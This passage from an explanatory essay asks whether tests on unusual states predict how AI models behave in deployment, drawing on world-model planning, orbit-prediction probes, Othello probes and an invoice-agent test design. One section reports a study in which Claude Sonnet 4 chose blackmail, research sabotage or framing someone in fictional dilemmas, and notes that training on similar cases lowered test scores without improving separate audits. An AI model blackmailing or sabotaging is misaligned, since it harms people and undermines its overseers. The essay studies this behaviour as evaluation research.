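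The table shows how often a planner using each model reached its goal. The first three models work from images, and the last is a Transformer that receives the exact positions and angles.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| Transformer with exact state | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

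LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model performed equally well on the training task, but one failed on Avoid-T about five times as often as the other. Performance on the training task therefore did not predict this difference.

The Transformer with the exact state learned from the same kind of expert data as LeWorldModel and succeeded every time on Avoid-T. LeWorldModel's drop on that task therefore doesn't prove that it had learned only the expert's habits. The image models may have failed because of how they represented unfamiliar scenes. On Stack-T, where the agent has to push the block in an unfamiliar way, even the Transformer got worse.

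Swapping actions while keeping the state fixed gives more direct evidence. The image models' predictions changed less where the expert's behavior was most uniform, as they would if the models partly ignored the action there. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small change may be correct.

The Transformer's success on Avoid-T is also the best defense of expert data, because it shows that such data allow a model to ignore actions but don't force it to. The outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, as it did with "abaa". More varied behavior in the training data reduces the ambiguity, as random walks did for the taxi networks, but Nam and colleagues note that it is hard to know when a mixture of behaviors covers enough combinations.

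### Planetary orbits and the limits of carry-over

A model could follow the right rule in every test and still not use it in deployment. The inductive-bias probe of Vafa and colleagues measures what a model carries over to new tasks. Their orbit model explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. But when the model was trained further to predict forces, its answers implied nonsensical laws, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

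The task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it copy the answers of the two most similar training cases. Its predictions implied Newton's law in all five samples.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighboring bins began training as unrelated symbols. After training, the tokens still encoded position only roughly, which makes distances hard to compute.

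Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. Two are enough in principle. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration follows from the force. They then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in the activations: the force, and the shape of the ellipse that the planet follows. The table shows R², where 1 is a perfect reading.

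| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given a long history of positions seem to fit an ellipse to those positions and continue along it. They also predicted ordinary orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by accuracy would choose one of them.

The difference could matter in deployment if, for example, a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through the recorded positions. The positions then come from two different ellipses, and a network that fits one ellipse to all of them will predict the wrong path. A network that computes the force needs only two positions from after the engine stops. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this. Nor did they repeat the further training that exposed the original model's flaws,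 so they showed that a network can represent the force but not that it would apply it to a new task. Their task was also easier than the original model's, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulated system.

The orbit result doesn't refute the forecast, because Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on a different task, while many deployed models handle new states with the same task and weights. The result is a stronger warning for developers who plan to adapt a model to new work.

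### Do test scores and later performance go together?

The most direct evidence would come from giving many models the same test on unreachable states and comparing their scores with their later failures in deployment. The experiments on Amidar, Othello and chess did not include data on failures in deployment.

Vafa and colleagues tested ten Othello networks, five that had learned the game and five untrained ones of the same designs. They ran the probe on each network and trained each one on three new tasks, such as deciding which color has more discs. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the probe's results and performance on the new tasks, and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better.

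But those figures show only the size of each correlation, not its direction. The summary score rises when a network treats equal boards more alike or different boards more differently, so a higher score should be better. Yet the published correlations between this score and accuracy are negative on all three tasks: −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with better probe scores tended to do worse. Without one untrained network, the −0.96 shrinks to about −0.4. The Transformer shows the same mismatch. Learning Othello left one of the probe's two measures almost unchanged and clearly lowered the other, but it raised the network's accuracy at deciding which color had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. This comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that a good probe score predicts success on new tasks.

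Witty and colleagues also found no consistent link in Amidar. They froze the early layers of each trained network and retrained the rest in a version where the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents with random openings had done best on the edited boards, but they did not consistently earn more reward after retraining. However, changing how the enemies move changes the transition rule, which is harder to cope with than a new state.

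Research on internal mechanisms is more encouraging. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to predict whether a language model will answer unfamiliar kinds of examples correctly. One method checks whether the model has computed the key intermediate variables of a task, and the other predicts correctness from the values of those variables. Both did better on unfamiliar examples than methods based on features with no known causal role. This supports the premise that a mechanism found in one setting can remain informative in another, and it suggests that evaluators should look at how a model produced its correct answers as well as count them.

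### When training includes cases like the test

A test that once predicted behavior well can stop doing so if developers train on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

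Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

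Another dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, looked much less like the test. Training on it lowered the test rate just as far with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Two models with nearly the same test score could therefore behave differently elsewhere, much as networks with nearly the same loss differed on broken strings.

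Unlike impossible states, these dilemmas can occur, and no transition rule defines the right answer. The audits were also tests rather than records of deployment. The result still matters for any forecast from test behavior, because a model trained on the test cases can pass them without learning the broader rule. A test kept out of training could still be informative, but evaluators would have to keep out similar cases as well as the exact ones.

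### A design for a more useful test

The invoice agent can illustrate how an evaluator might build a test with these problems in mind.

1. **Define the state and the setup.** List every variable that the rules need, the permitted starts and the agent's actions. Then list the faults and other actors that deployment could add. Here the variables are the folder and the receipt, and the additions include crashes and colleagues who pay bills by hand.

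2. **Edit one variable.** Add a receipt to an open invoice and leave everything else alone. If several things change at once, as they usually do when another player takes over a game, a failure doesn't reveal which change caused it. Witty and colleagues distinguish edits that add or remove an object from edits that change one of its properties, and a good test should include both.

3. **Compute the correct answer before running the model.** An open invoice with a receipt needs no payment. Set aside any state where the rules give no answer, or where deployment would change the answer, such as a paid-folder invoice without a receipt.

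4. **Match the edit with a reachable one.** Put a different invoice in the paid folder together with its receipt. This also adds a receipt file, but the agent could have produced it. The agent should still pay the original invoice. An agent that stops whenever an unexpected receipt appears would pass the impossible case and fail this one.

5. **Include an unedited control.** Run the original files through the same editing software without changing their contents, in case the software itself affects the agent. If the edited task might simply be harder, train a second agent on edited cases, as in the Amidar study. If the edit changes activations instead of files, check the later activations too.

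6. **Increase the distance gradually.** Start with one misplaced receipt, then try several, and then combine them with other faults. Nam and colleagues offer a way to measure distance. They first check that each variable is familiar on its own, for example by requiring at least 95% of test values to be more typical than the rarest 1% of training values. Then they measure how often the full combination was similarly typical. If accuracy falls suddenly at some distance, the forecast shouldn't extend beyond it.

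7. **Score rule-following separately from quality.** Record whether the agent paid each bill exactly once, and separately how quickly it finished and how clearly it reported the problem. In one navigation task that Nam and colleagues tested, every model predicted new routes more accurately than familiar ones over 25 steps. Yet the success rate of planning with LeWorldModel fell from 89% to 81%. A single score would have hidden one of these results.

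To find out whether the test predicts behavior in deployment, evaluators could give it to several dozen agents before release and then, after release, count how often each agent pays a bill twice after a real crash. They should compare these counts with the agents' scores on both this test and a test with ordinary invoices, because testing impossible states is worth the extra work only if it predicts double payments better than the ordinary test does.
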